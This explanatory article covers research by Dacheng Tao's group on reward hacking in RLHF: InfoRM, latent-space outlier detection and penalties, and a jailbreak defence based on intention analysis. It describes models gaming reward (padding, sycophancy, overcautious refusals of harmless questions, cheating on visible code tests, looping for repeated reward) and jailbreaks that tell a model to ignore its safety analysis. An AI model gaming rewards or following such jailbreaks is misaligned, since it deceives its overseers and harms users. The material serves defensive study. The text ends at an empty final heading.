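# Dacheng Tao's work on reward hacking in reinforcement learning from human feedback

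## Dacheng Tao and the problem of reward hacking

Dacheng Tao is a machine learning researcher and Distinguished University Professor at Nanyang Technological University (NTU) in Singapore. Tao is the last author of three linked papers from 2024 and 2025 on reward hacking, in which an AI system earns a high score in training without doing what people wanted the score to measure. The papers study the problem in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way to turn a pretrained language model into an assistant that people find helpful.

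RLHF uses a second network, the reward model, as a stand-in for human judgment, because people can't grade every response a language model produces in training. The reward model is imperfect, and its imperfections matter more the harder the language model trains against it.

### Career and role in the papers

Tao completed a PhD at the University of London in 2007 on subspace methods, which project high-dimensional data such as images onto a few informative dimensions. In 2016 Tao was a professor at the University of Technology Sydney. Academia Europaea's *Dacheng Tao*, a biography that Tao last edited in August that year, lists computer vision, data mining, image processing and surveillance among Tao's research interests. By April 2020 Tao was at the University of Sydney as inaugural director of an AI centre named after the robotics company UBTECH, according to *Professor Dacheng Tao* (2020),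 a page from Australia's council of learned academies (ACOLA). Nanyang Technological University's staff page, *Meet Our People*, also lists industry posts as chief scientist of AI at UBTECH, senior vice president at the Chinese online retailer JD.com, and inaugural director of JD.com's research institute, JD Explore Academy. Tao is also the inaugural director of NTU's Generative AI Lab.

Tao's later biographies mention safety. HUN-REN's *Tao Dacheng*, a 2025 speaker profile from the Hungarian research network, lists AI safety and trustworthy AI among Tao's recent interests, alongside deep learning theory and quantum machine learning, and credits Tao with over 1,200 publications. The profile doesn't include Tao's views on how dangerous AI is or what anyone should do about it, and papers with five or six authors are weak evidence of any one author's views.

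Yuchun Miao of Wuhan University is the first author of all three reward hacking papers, and Lefei Zhang, also at Wuhan, is the corresponding author. In machine learning, the first author is usually the person who did most of the work, and the last is usually a senior researcher who supervised or advised, so "Tao's work" here means the work of a group. In *InfoRM*, Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built a reward model that discards information irrelevant to human preference. In *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF*, Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) left the reward model unchanged and penalised a change in the final layer of the language model. The group returned to the earlier idea in October 2025. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) used InfoRM's internal representation to detect and penalise suspicious responses.

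### How RLHF works

RLHF has three steps. In the first, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), people write good responses to sample prompts, and a pretrained model learns to imitate them. The resulting SFT model is a decent assistant, but expert demonstrations are expensive and cover only part of what people want.

Next comes the reward model. For a given prompt, people see two responses and choose the better one, which is a good deal easier than writing a response from scratch. The reward model usually starts as a copy of the SFT model with an extra layer that outputs a single number, the reward. The Bradley-Terry model, an old formula for paired comparisons, connects these numbers to the choices:

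$$p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)} + e^{r(x,y_l)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the chosen response, $y_l$ the rejected one, $r$ the reward, and $\sigma$ the logistic function, which maps any number to a probability between 0 and 1. If two responses have equal rewards, the formula predicts an even split. If one reward is higher by 1, it predicts that people will choose the higher-scoring response about 73% of the time, and if it is higher by 3, about 95%. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$. Only the difference between rewards enters the formula, so adding 10 to every reward would change nothing, and a reward of 4 is meaningful only in comparison with other rewards.

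The last step is reinforcement learning. The language model in training, now called the policy, starts as a copy of the SFT model. It writes a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the policy so that high-scoring responses become more likely. PPO moves in small steps and limits how far one batch of responses can shift the policy. In *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF*, Miao and colleagues write the objective with the charge that developers commonly add to it:

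$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)} \left[ r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi^{\mathrm{SFT}}(y \mid x)} \right]$$

Here $D$ is the set of prompts, $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the policy gives response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi^{\mathrm{SFT}}(y \mid x)$ is the same probability for the SFT model. The second term is the KL penalty, and $\beta$ sets its weight. The logarithm, averaged over the policy's own responses, is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. If the policy has become ten times as likely as the SFT model to give some response, the penalty for that response is about $2.3\beta$, and the shift is worthwhile only if the response earns at least that much extra reward.

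The penalty keeps the policy near responses for which the reward model had relevant training data. But it also penalizes every unusual choice of wording, whether or not the wording makes the answer worse, because a response's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (words or pieces of words). Both 2025 papers start from the objection that a penalty heavy enough to stop reward hacking tends to stop some real improvement too.

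### Reward up, quality down

Researchers can't plot reward hacking as it happens with real users, because they would have to plot the reward against the human preference that the reward model is supposed to estimate. They use simulations instead. In *InfoRM*, Miao and colleagues used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human raters, built on Vicuna-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters. The SFT model generated two responses to each instruction, the gold model ranked them, and the researchers trained a smaller reward model, with at most 1.4 billion parameters, on the rankings. They then trained the policy against the smaller model only, while tracking both models' scores.

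With an ordinary reward model and no KL penalty, both scores rise at first. Then the gold score, which the small model was trained to copy, falls while the learned score keeps rising. When the researchers repeated the experiment with a quarter of the rankings reversed to imitate disagreement among annotators, the ordinary reward model became much less stable.

Because the gold model is itself a learned network with flaws, these curves measure how a small model diverges from a larger one, not from human judgment. They still show that a reward can keep rising long after it has stopped tracking its target, so a developer who watched only the learned reward would think the training run was succeeding.

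The symptoms of reward hacking in responses are fairly mundane. The policy repeats itself, pads its answers, or becomes overcautious. It imitates the style of a good answer without the substance, or produces a well-formed response that misses what the user asked for.

Miao and colleagues attribute these habits to what they call reward misgeneralization, in which many different rules fit the same set of human choices. If longer answers usually won in the training data because they contained more content, a reward model that counts words will predict those choices nearly as well as one that recognises content, and the data doesn't require it to learn the better rule. The difference shows up only when the policy starts producing long, empty answers, which were rare among the original pairs. Overcaution plausibly has a similar origin, in comparisons where a refusal was the right response to a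 harmful request.

Tao and Miao's papers deal mostly with the exploitation of surface features, such as length and flattery, but much of the work on reward hacking in 2025 and 2026 concerns other kinds. In a survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) distinguish these as fabricated reasoning, manipulation of an AI judge, and tampering with the tests or tools used to check a system. These kinds can occur without a reward model fitted to human rankings. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) seeded a small model with degenerate answers that language-model judges sometimes accept, then trained it on mathematics problems with such a judge. For each kind of answer, they multiplied how often the model gave it by how often the judge wrongly accepted it. The kind with the highest product was the first loophole exploited in all 12 of the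 main runs where exploitation occurred. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) put language models into small grid worlds where the visible reward differs from a hidden measure of what the designer intended. On a circuit meant for laps, GPT-5-mini stepped back and forth between two cells to collect the same reward repeatedly. The prompts did not state the goal, and stating it helped one of the other models a good deal but did not close the gap between visible and hidden reward. Further reinforcement learning, on models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, widened the gap.

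### The same problem in image generators

Tao was also last author of *Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a study of reward hacking in models that produce an image by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. Developers can fine-tune such a model on a learned score for beauty or human preference, and the model can exploit that score just as a language model can exploit a reward model. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues used Stable Diffusion v1.4, with 50 steps per image, and looked for causes of reward hacking in the training procedure.

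One suspected cause of reward hacking was that earlier methods scored only the finished image and ignored the steps leading to it. Zhang and colleagues added a critic, a small network that predicts the final score from a half-finished image. The reward for each step is the actual final score minus that prediction, so a step earns credit when the image scores higher than predicted. Ordinary reinforcement learning methods subtract a similar baseline, but here the model also updates separately at each step.

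The other suspected cause was the critic, which might stay biased toward what it learned early in training. Previous work had found that dormant neurons, which hardly respond to any input, hinder learning, and recommended resetting them. In this critic, however, resetting the dormant neurons made reward hacking worse, while resetting the active ones reduced it. The researchers suggest that dormant neurons limit overfitting. Their final method, TDPO-R, resets the critic's active neurons every ten epochs.

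To measure hacking without a gold model, the researchers trained on one score and evaluated on others. If a model's beauty score rises while independent preference scores stall or fall, it has probably learned the quirks of the beauty score. TDPO-R did better on this test than two established methods, DDPO and AlignProp, including on animals absent from the training prompts. Resetting neurons also worked better than a KL penalty. TDPO-R's images were more varied too. When every method was tuned to the same beauty score of about 7, AlignProp produced a single painting style, while DDPO produced photographs with similar sunlight and grassy backgrounds, even for "shark" and "fish". However, the held-out scores also come from learned models, which may share blind spots with the score used in training. The explanation of the dormant neurons is also based on a single type of critic, a five-layer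 network on top of the reward model's own encoder.

### Intention analysis against jailbreaks

A jailbreak is a prompt written to get around a model's safety training, often by hiding a harmful request inside a role-play or an elaborate scenario. *Intention Analysis Makes LLMs A Good Jailbreak Defender* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2024), with Tao again as last author, proposed a defence that needs no retraining. The model first states the essential intention behind the user's message, with attention to safety, ethics and legality. In a second turn, it is instructed to answer the message based on that intention while following its safety policy.

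Across eight models, the defence cut the share of successful attacks by 48.2 percentage points on average. In the five most vulnerable models, the rate fell from 72.7% to 3.79%. For most of the attacks, though, the researchers counted a response as safe if it contained a stock refusal phrase, which is a crude test. The defence also increased Vicuna-7B's time per prompt from 10.2 to 17.3 seconds.

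Zhang and colleagues say that the method does not significantly compromise helpfulness, but their own figures are more mixed. On AlpacaEval, a benchmark of ordinary requests, the win rate fell from 78.8% to 69.6% for Llama3-8B-Instruct and from 86.4% to 78.6% for DeepSeek-67B-Chat, while two of the other six models improved slightly. Accuracy on a test of general knowledge dropped by about a point.

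It is also unclear whether analysing intentions is what prevents the jailbreaks. When the researchers replaced the stated intention with a placeholder or random tokens, attack success rose but stayed below 10% on a set of hand-written jailbreaks. They attribute this to the format of the exchange. A model seems less likely to follow a jailbreak right after an exchange formatted as a safety check, even if the stated intention is meaningless. Identifying the intention also does not guarantee a safe response. MPT-30B-Chat identified it nearly every time and still gave harmful responses to 19.3% of the prompts in one set.

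Three of Tao's coauthors have since extended the idea, without Tao, to models that take images as well as text. *AMIA*, by Zhang, Miao and colleagues, combines it with masking parts of the image that have little to do with the text. They report that the average defence success rate rose from 52.4% to 81.7%.

Later tests of the text version are less favourable. *Reactivating Alignment* (2026), a paper on a competing defence, compares the two on newer models, Qwen-2.5-14B and Llama-3.1-8B. It finds that intention analysis gives similar or slightly better protection overall but does poorly against some complex jailbreaks. These include AutoDAN, an automated attack whose success rate Zhang and colleagues had held to 10.5% or less on every model they tried it on. The paper suggests that the defence fails because the request for an analysis is itself only a prompt, which an attack can tell the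 model to ignore. The paper's example of this failure uses a variant that saves computation by doing the analysis and the answer in one pass. Zhang and colleagues had already found that variant much weaker on one of the models they tested, ChatGLM-6B, where 39.0% of attacks in one set got through, compared with 6.12% when the defence used two turns.

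## A reward model that discards irrelevant information

InfoRM, the first of the group's three methods, changes only the reward model in RLHF. It is meant to reduce reward misgeneralization, which occurs when a reward model relies on features, such as length, that correlate with what people want but aren't what they want.

### Reward misgeneralization

A reward model that has learned to count words instead of recognising content is hard to correct. Collecting more comparisons of the same kind won't help, and testing on held-out comparisons won't expose the problem, because length and content are correlated in those comparisons too.

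Miao and colleagues apply the term to two different failures. In the first, a feature such as length predicts human choices in both the training data and new data from the same source, but for the wrong reason. In the second, a large network can memorise features that predict choices only by accident in one particular training set. The second is ordinary overfitting, and compression is a familiar remedy for it. It is much less obvious whether compression also helps with length.

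### How InfoRM works

A standard reward model turns a prompt and a response into a long internal vector, then computes the reward from that vector with one linear layer. InfoRM puts a narrow, noisy stage between the vector and the reward:

1. An encoder, which is the language model plus a new final layer, outputs a mean $m$ and a standard deviation $s$ for each of up to 128 dimensions.
2. Random noise $\varepsilon$ from a standard normal distribution turns these into a latent vector, $z = m + s\varepsilon$.
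3. A small network $g$ converts $z$ into the reward.

The noise limits how much information each dimension of this stage can carry. A single exact number could encode an entire response in its decimal places, but noise blurs the number so that only differences that are large compared with the noise can be recovered.

The ideal training objective is

$$\max\; I(S;Y) - \beta\, I(X;S \mid Y)$$

Here $X$ is the text, $S$ the latent representation, and $Y$ the human ranking. $I$ is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. The first term rewards a representation that predicts the ranking. The second penalises whatever the representation still reveals about the text once the ranking is known, such as its topic or wording. The weight $\beta$ sets the balance between prediction and compression. At zero, there is no penalty and InfoRM can behave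 like a standard reward model. If $\beta$ is too high, the optimal representation is pure noise, which predicts nothing.

Neither quantity is practical to compute exactly for text, so Miao and colleagues maximise a lower bound:

$$I(S;Y) - \beta I(X;S \mid Y) \;\ge\; I(S;Y) - \beta I(X;S) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\big[\log q(Y \mid z)\big] - \beta\, \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(z \mid X)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0,1)\big)\big]$$

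The first step charges for everything the representation reveals about the text, which can only be a larger amount. The second step uses two stand-ins. The accuracy of the network's own predictions, $q$, replaces $I(S;Y)$, and the divergence of the encoder's output from a standard normal distribution replaces $I(X;S)$. For one comparison between a chosen response $w$ and a rejected response $l$, the resulting loss is

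$$-\log \sigma\big(g(z_w) - g(z_l)\big) + \beta\,\big(\mathrm{KL}_w + \mathrm{KL}_l\big)$$

The first part is the usual Bradley-Terry loss. The second is a penalty on the two latent vectors, separate from the KL penalty on the policy, which compares token probabilities.

In a single dimension, the price is

$$\mathrm{KL} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(m^2 + s^2 - 1 - \ln s^2\big)$$

A dimension with $m = 2$ and $s = 0.5$ clearly distinguishes a response from a typical one, and its penalty is about 2.32 before weighting by $\beta$. A dimension with $m = 0.2$ and $s = 0.9$ is hard to tell from pure noise, and its penalty is about 0.03. At $\beta = 0.1$, the setting that worked best in the paper, the informative dimension adds 0.23 to the loss for one response, or 0.46 if both responses in a pair use it. A reward model that gives both responses the same reward has a Bradley-Terry loss of $\ln 2$, about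 0.69, so better prediction can reduce the loss by at most that much on average. The penalty would outweigh this reduction if more than a few of the 128 dimensions were strongly informative.

The first step of the bound also affects what InfoRM can discard. Because the encoder's only input is the text, $I(X;S)$ equals $I(X;S \mid Y)$ plus $I(S;Y)$, so the trained loss penalises relevant information as well as irrelevant information. The model keeps a feature if it improves prediction by more than the penalty it adds. A memorised detail that helps with one pair will rarely do that. Length might do it easily, since it predicts many choices and takes little information to encode. Under this objective, anything that predicts the ranking counts as relevant. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025) raise a similar objection in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*,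 arguing that compression in general can't guarantee the removal of a bias that the objective doesn't explicitly include.

Miao and colleagues also state a theorem that puts an upper bound on the expected gap between a reward model's true loss and its training loss. The bound falls as $I(X;S)$ falls. They take the proof from an earlier paper on motion estimation that Tao coauthored. The theorem gives a reason to expect less overfitting when $I(X;S)$ is low, but it defines both losses over the same distribution of data. Reward hacking happens after the policy has moved away from that distribution, where the theorem doesn't apply.

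### The 2024 experiments

The simulation with a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model used a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model as the policy. With InfoRM, the gold and learned scores both kept rising throughout training instead of diverging as they had with the standard reward model. This happened whether the rankings were clean or had 25% of their labels flipped.

Miao and colleagues then kept the flipped labels and varied other conditions. Switching to InfoRM raised the final gold score more than enlarging the standard reward model did, and larger versions of InfoRM did better. On prompts from Flan, a collection of instructions not used to train the reward models, the standard model's results deteriorated sharply while InfoRM's stayed fairly steady. A KL penalty helped the standard model at weights up to 0.001 and hurt the final result at higher weights, but the standard model did not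 match InfoRM at any weight they tried.

Random label flips test resistance to noise. They don't create a consistently misleading feature like length, so the runs with flipped labels are better evidence about overfitting than about spurious features.

For a more realistic test using human comparisons, the researchers trained Vicuna-7B on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, and trained a separate model to summarise Reddit posts. GPT-4 judged each pair of responses twice, with the order reversed the second time. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that the InfoRM policy won and lost; the rest were ties. WARM and the ensemble are rival reward-model methods.

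| Opponent | Anthropic-Helpful | Anthropic-Harmless | AlpacaFarm | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 57.0 / 16.0 | 57.1 / 16.6 | 48.9 / 20.2 | 73.1 / 9.5 |
| Standard reward model | 54.5 / 12.0 | 54.2 / 13.3 | 45.1 / 23.5 | 70.4 / 11.6 |
| Standard with KL penalty | 49.0 / 19.5 | 44.3 / 11.4 | 38.5 / 26.3 | 68.6 / 9.8 |
| Ensemble | 43.1 / 23.8 | 49.3 / 15.9 | 37.3 / 24.9 | 61.4 / 10.5 |
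| WARM | 41.1 / 25.5 | 49.3 / 12.2 | 30.3 / 29.2 | 63.1 / 18.3 |

The comparison was reasonably fair to the competing methods, because the researchers tried several learning rates and KL weights and reported the results against the best settings. InfoRM won more often than it lost in every comparison, but it led WARM by only about one point on AlpacaFarm, whose prompts come from outside the training data. Combining InfoRM with WARM also worked well, beating WARM alone by 67.9% to 7.9% on Anthropic-Harmless.

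Miao and colleagues acknowledge that the wording of GPT-4's instructions affects these win rates. In their October 2025 paper, they report nearly identical figures for a setting they describe as low-risk for hacking, with two helpful prompts for every harmless one. Harmless prompts had produced more hacking in their experiments.

### Accuracy and length

If InfoRM generalises better, it should also rank unfamiliar responses more accurately. The October 2025 paper tests this on four language models. On RewardBench, a general test for reward models, accuracy rose from 64.9% to 68.7% with Llama2-7B and from 77.3% to 78.5% with Qwen2.5-7B. The other two models gained a little over two points each. On held-out Anthropic comparisons, which resemble the training data, most differences were under half a point in either direction, except that Llama3-8B gained 2.4 points on harmlessness.

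One would expect this pattern if the bottleneck removes cues that work only on familiar data. But the gains are smallest, between 0.4 and 1.2 points, on RM-Bench, the benchmark that most directly tests whether a reward model's scores depend on style instead of content.

In the 2024 paper, Miao and colleagues tracked average response length on a dozen datasets during training. Policies trained with InfoRM wrote much shorter answers than those trained with the standard reward model. This could be because InfoRM removed a length bias, but it could also reflect a general reduction in hacking, since hacked responses are often long and repetitive. A more direct test of length bias would hold the content fixed, vary the length and record the reward.

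They also found that the InfoRM policy was less overcautious. When asked about keeping a chinchilla as a pet, the policy trained with the standard reward model refused, citing ethical principles, and repeatedly urged the user to seek support. The InfoRM policy described the animal's diet, housing and need for company.

### Other ways to improve a reward model

An ensemble scores each response with several reward models, then takes the average or the lowest score, or subtracts a penalty when the models disagree. This helps if their flaws differ, but models trained on the same comparisons may all favour longer responses. Running several large models also takes a lot of compute. WARM averages the weights of several trained reward models into one network, so only that network has to be run.

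ODIN targets length by training a reward model with two outputs, one for length and one for other aspects of quality, and using only the quality output in reinforcement learning. In 2025, Hong and colleagues proposed controlling the norms (sizes) of a reward model's internal vectors, because an unusually large vector can produce an extreme reward when the final layer is linear.

Li and colleagues proposed a method called DIR in a paper at ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference. The second term of DIR's training objective penalizes mutual information between the predicted preference and a named attribute, such as which response is longer. A small extra network learns to predict that attribute from the reward model's internal vectors, and the reward model is trained to make that prediction fail. DIR can remove a bias even when it predicts human choices, which InfoRM's objective does not guarantee,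 but a developer must first know about the bias and label it.

In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) instead search for the flaws. They train one language model, the hacker, to earn high rewards from a fixed reward model without being detected. A classifier, the auditor, learns to recognise the hacker's responses from the reward model's internal activations. Later, during ordinary RLHF, the auditor reduces the reward of any response that looks exploitative.

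### Tests by other teams

WARM, ODIN and the ensemble methods appeared before InfoRM or at about the same time. At least three later teams, including those behind DIR and adversarial auditing, have tested InfoRM. Each was presenting a rival method, and researchers often tune their own method more carefully than a baseline.

Li and colleagues trained two Llama models with PPO and averaged their accuracy over nine benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, coding and instruction following. Llama3.1-8B-Instruct scored 62.83% before this training, 62.80% after training with InfoRM and 66.20% with DIR. The other model, which had not been through RLHF, started at 55.68%. It scored 55.34% with InfoRM, the lowest result of the six methods they tried, and 59.25% with DIR.

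About four-fifths of DIR's lead on Llama3.1 comes from one benchmark, TriviaQA, where DIR scored 55.86% and InfoRM 30.56%. The other four methods also gained at least 14 points there over the starting model. PPO on general instructions is unlikely to have taught the model that many facts, so the gains may come more from how it phrased its answers.

Li and colleagues' sycophancy test is more favourable to InfoRM, and it bears on whether compression can weaken a feature that predicts human choices. They added "Yes, you are right" to some of the responses in the training comparisons, then tested the reward models on pairs in which the worse response carried the phrase. When 70% of the added phrases had been in preferred responses, InfoRM was 3.5 to 4.6 percentage points more accurate than a standard reward model. When 30% had been, its advantage was 0.2 to 1.4 points. InfoRM helped most where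 the phrase had been a misleading sign of quality, even though nothing in its objective is specific to the phrase. DIR, which was trained with the phrase labelled as a bias, was more accurate still in eight of the nine settings.

Beigi and colleagues compared more of the methods, on three kinds of hacking. Sycophancy here is how often a model gives in when a user disputes a correct answer, and code gaming is how often it cheats on visible tests instead of solving the problem. These are their results for Llama-3.1-8B:

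| Method | Sycophancy (%) | Helpfulness | Length (tokens) | Code gaming (%) | Problems solved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 34.1 | 44.8 | 142 | 3.8 | 31.6 |
| Standard reward model | 67.6 | 79.2 | 341 | 56.9 | 37.1 |
| Standard with KL penalty | 53.8 | 70.1 | 261 | 43.7 | 34.8 |
| Ensemble | 49.8 | 66.9 | 219 | 40.6 | 36.5 |
| ODIN | 48.4 | 67.2 | 192 | 38.2 | 36.4 |
| InfoRM | 43.7 | 65.2 | 206 | 36.1 | 36.0 |
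| Adversarial auditing | 36.4 | 78.6 | 157 | 18.4 | 38.4 |

InfoRM substantially reduced all three kinds of hacking. It beat the ensemble and ODIN on sycophancy with every model tested, though ODIN, which was designed to address length, produced shorter answers. On Llama-3.1-8B, however, InfoRM's helpfulness was 14 points lower than the standard reward model's. In the same sycophancy experiment, GPT-4o preferred the InfoRM policy to the SFT model 63.7% of the time, compared with 62.3% for the standard reward model's policy. That advantage is far smaller than one would expect from the 2024 comparisons, although the models, data and judge were different.

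InfoRM's worst result is in mathematics. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) tested it with the recommended settings, 128 dimensions and a weight of 0.1, and found that accuracy dropped severely as PPO progressed. The policy often produced truncated solutions without a final answer in the required format, so the grading program had nothing to mark. Miao and colleagues had chosen those settings using conversations about harmlessness, and a bottleneck tuned on such data may discard features that matter in a mathematical solution, such as whether it is complete.

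## Detecting and penalising outlying responses

InfoRM scores each response and also maps it to a point in a latent space, usually of 128 dimensions. In the 2024 paper, Miao and colleagues noticed that hacked responses tend to lie far from the SFT model's responses in this space. They used this distance to monitor reward hacking during training, and in October 2025 they introduced a penalty based on it.

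### How GPT-4 labels hacked responses

To find out where hacked responses land, the researchers first had to identify them. They showed GPT-4 a user's question with a single response and asked about three faults: severe repetition, refusing a harmless question out of excessive concern about safety, and straying far from the question. GPT-4 could answer only yes, no or invalid.

The examples in the papers are obvious. When asked about weird Christmas traditions, one policy described a few and then repeatedly wished the user a happy holiday season. Another refused to explain how to put out food for wild deer, much like the refusal to discuss chinchillas.

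In *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF*, Miao and colleagues report that people agreed with GPT-4's labels more than 95% of the time. That is reassuring, although high agreement is easier to reach if most responses are clearly fine. The bigger limitation is that the list of faults leaves out flattery and confident errors. A persuasive wrong answer would count as normal, so the findings about "hacked" responses apply only to a few obvious kinds of hacking.

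### Where hacked responses land

In 2024 the researchers used InfoRM to encode responses to 16 datasets from the SFT model and from policies after RLHF. They plotted the results with t-SNE, which reduces many dimensions to two while keeping close neighbours together. Most of the hacked responses lay well outside the region of the SFT responses. This held when they changed the number of latent dimensions or the strength of compression. The October 2025 paper reports the same pattern with Llama2-7B, Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, each on 15 datasets.

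The pattern was much less reliable in a standard reward model's internal space, where responses were more scattered and some of the outliers were ordinary. Miao and colleagues attribute the difference to compression. A standard model's internal vector retains many details of topic and wording, so a response can stand out for reasons unrelated to its quality. InfoRM's training objective discourages retaining such details, so fewer responses should stand out for those reasons.

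That explanation is plausible, but each paper supports the contrast with only one pair of maps, and t-SNE preserves neighbourhoods much better than distances. Distances measured directly in the standard model's space would have been stronger evidence.

### The Cluster Separation Index

The 2024 paper condenses these maps into one number, the Cluster Separation Index (CSI):

1. An algorithm called DBSCAN groups the policy's responses into clusters in InfoRM's latent space.
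2. For each cluster, CSI takes the straight-line distance $d_i$ from the cluster's centre to the nearest SFT response.
3. It multiplies each distance by the number of responses in the cluster, $|C_i|$, and adds up the results: $\mathrm{CSI} = \sum_i |C_i|\, d_i$.

Suppose 90 of 100 responses form a cluster 0.2 units from the nearest SFT response, and the other 10 form a cluster 8 units away. CSI is then 18 + 80 = 98. If all 100 were in the near cluster, it would be 20.

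When the researchers trained a policy against a standard reward model on Anthropic's helpfulness data, CSI jumped between training steps 600 and 700 and stayed high. Outliers appeared on the maps at the same point. With InfoRM as the reward model, CSI stayed much lower throughout.

They also proposed a rule for stopping training automatically. At each evaluation, the rule compares the latest change in CSI with the average of all earlier changes, and stops training if the latest is more than ten times as large. If CSI had been changing by about 2 per evaluation, a change of more than 20 would stop training. The rule ignores direction, so a sudden fall would also stop training.

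CSI has no natural scale, because it grows with the number of responses and with the units of the latent space. DBSCAN leaves isolated points unclustered, but the paper's pseudocode appears to treat them all as one extra cluster. If these outliers were scattered on every side of the SFT responses, their centre could fall among those responses, and CSI would miss them. Miao and colleagues themselves mention that detection is delayed and that generating test responses during training takes extra computation.

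### Mahalanobis distance and MOP

The October 2025 paper drops the clustering and measures each response separately, using Mahalanobis distance. This is a distance that takes into account how much the SFT responses normally vary in each direction:

$$D(z) = \sqrt{(z-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu)}$$

Here $z$ is the response's latent vector, and $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the SFT responses' latent vectors. The covariance matrix describes how much these vectors vary along each dimension and how the dimensions vary together.

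In a two-dimensional example, suppose the SFT responses are centred on (0, 0), with variance 4 along the first axis, 0.25 along the second and no correlation. The points (3, 0) and (0, 3) are equally far from the centre by ordinary distance. But the squared Mahalanobis distance is 9/4 = 2.25 for the first point and 9/0.25 = 36 for the second, because a shift of 3 is common along the first axis and extremely rare along the second.

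If the SFT responses follow a Gaussian distribution, their squared distances follow a chi-squared distribution, which gives the probability $p$ that an SFT response would lie at least as far out as a given response. In the example, $p$ is about 0.32 for (3, 0) and 0.00000002 for (0, 3). The Mahalanobis Outlier Probability (MOP) is the share of the policy's responses with $p$ below a threshold such as 0.01. At that threshold, only (0, 3) counts as an outlier.

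On Llama2-7B's responses to AlpacaFarm prompts, Mahalanobis distance separated hacked responses from the rest, but the two groups overlapped heavily under ordinary distance. CSI uses ordinary distance, so the overlap is also a reason to doubt it.

MOP's probabilities are less exact than they look, for two reasons that Miao and colleagues give in footnotes. Before the test, they apply an additional mapping that makes hacked responses stand out more. They also keep only samples inside a high-probability ellipsoid, so that the data look Gaussian. If this filter removes the more unusual SFT responses before $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are estimated, the estimated spread will be too small and the test will flag more than 1% of ordinary SFT responses, though how many more is unclear. MOP stayed low early in training, when the policy was still close to the SFT model, so false alarms were probably uncommon.

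MOP rose sharply for the standard reward model later in training, as outliers appeared on the maps. The paper shows this match in plots but gives no count of how many flagged responses GPT-4 had labelled as hacked, or how many hacked responses the test missed.

Early stopping provides better evidence that MOP is useful. The researchers used MOP to decide when to stop training Llama2-7B against a standard reward model. GPT-4 judged the resulting policy much better than one trained to the end, and better than one trained with a KL penalty. Nothing in that training run had pushed MOP down, and the final judgment didn't depend on InfoRM. But they reported this test only on AlpacaFarm and Anthropic-Helpful, not on the harmlessness prompts where hacking was more common.

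### Penalising distance during training

Information Bottleneck Latent regularization (IBL) subtracts the same distance from the reward:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\, r(x,y) - \gamma\, D(z) \,\big]$$

Here $z$ is InfoRM's latent vector for the prompt and response together, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. At $\gamma = 0.1$, the value that worked best, the penalty would reduce the rewards of the two points in the example by 0.15 and 0.6.

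Unlike the KL penalty, IBL adds no penalty for unusual wording if the latent vector stays the same. The penalty applies to one response at a time, although Miao and colleagues call it a "distribution-level" constraint. A policy whose responses all had latent vectors exactly at the SFT mean would therefore receive no penalty, however little variety they had.

IBL also takes little compute because the mean and covariance can be stored in advance, whereas a KL penalty requires the SFT model's probabilities for each new response. However, IBL requires an InfoRM model, which other developers would have to train first.

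### The link to pessimistic reinforcement learning

Miao and colleagues argue that IBL is theoretically equivalent to pessimistic reinforcement learning, in which the policy maximises the lowest reward consistent with the data. This discourages the policy from relying on high scores in regions where the reward model was trained on little data.

The argument starts with a linear reward, $r = \theta^\top h$, where $h$ is the latent vector and $\theta$ a vector of weights. Training produces an estimate $\hat\theta$, but nearby weights would fit the human choices almost as well. Miao and colleagues assume that the true weights lie in an ellipsoid around $\hat\theta$ whose size depends on a constant $B$. The ellipsoid is wide in directions where the training responses varied little, because such data says little about those weights. For any one response, the lowest reward within the ellipsoid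 is

$$\hat\theta^\top h - \sqrt{B}\,\sqrt{h^\top \Sigma^{-1} h}$$

The second term is a Mahalanobis distance from zero. Measuring the distance from the SFT mean instead, and replacing $\sqrt{B}$ with $\gamma$, gives the IBL penalty. The change of centre is reasonable because rewards matter only relative to each other.

The proof's assumptions are harder to accept. It assumes that the reward is computed with a linear formula, but InfoRM uses a small nonlinear network. It also assumes that the SFT model produced the responses in the human comparisons. Miao and colleagues defend this assumption by noting that developers usually collect comparisons that way, but in their own experiments the comparisons came from Anthropic, while the SFT models had learned from a separate collection of chatbot conversations. Finally, the proof assumes that the chosen and rejected responses are independent, which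 is unlikely because two responses to the same prompt share a topic.

The derivation also has a gap. Pessimistic reinforcement learning, as the paper first writes it, uses the one set of weights that gives the policy the lowest average reward. The next step chooses the worst weights separately for each response. The paper treats the two as equal, but the second is generally stricter. The argument therefore gives a good reason for a penalty of this shape, but "equivalent" is too strong for the system the researchers trained.

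### Results on four models

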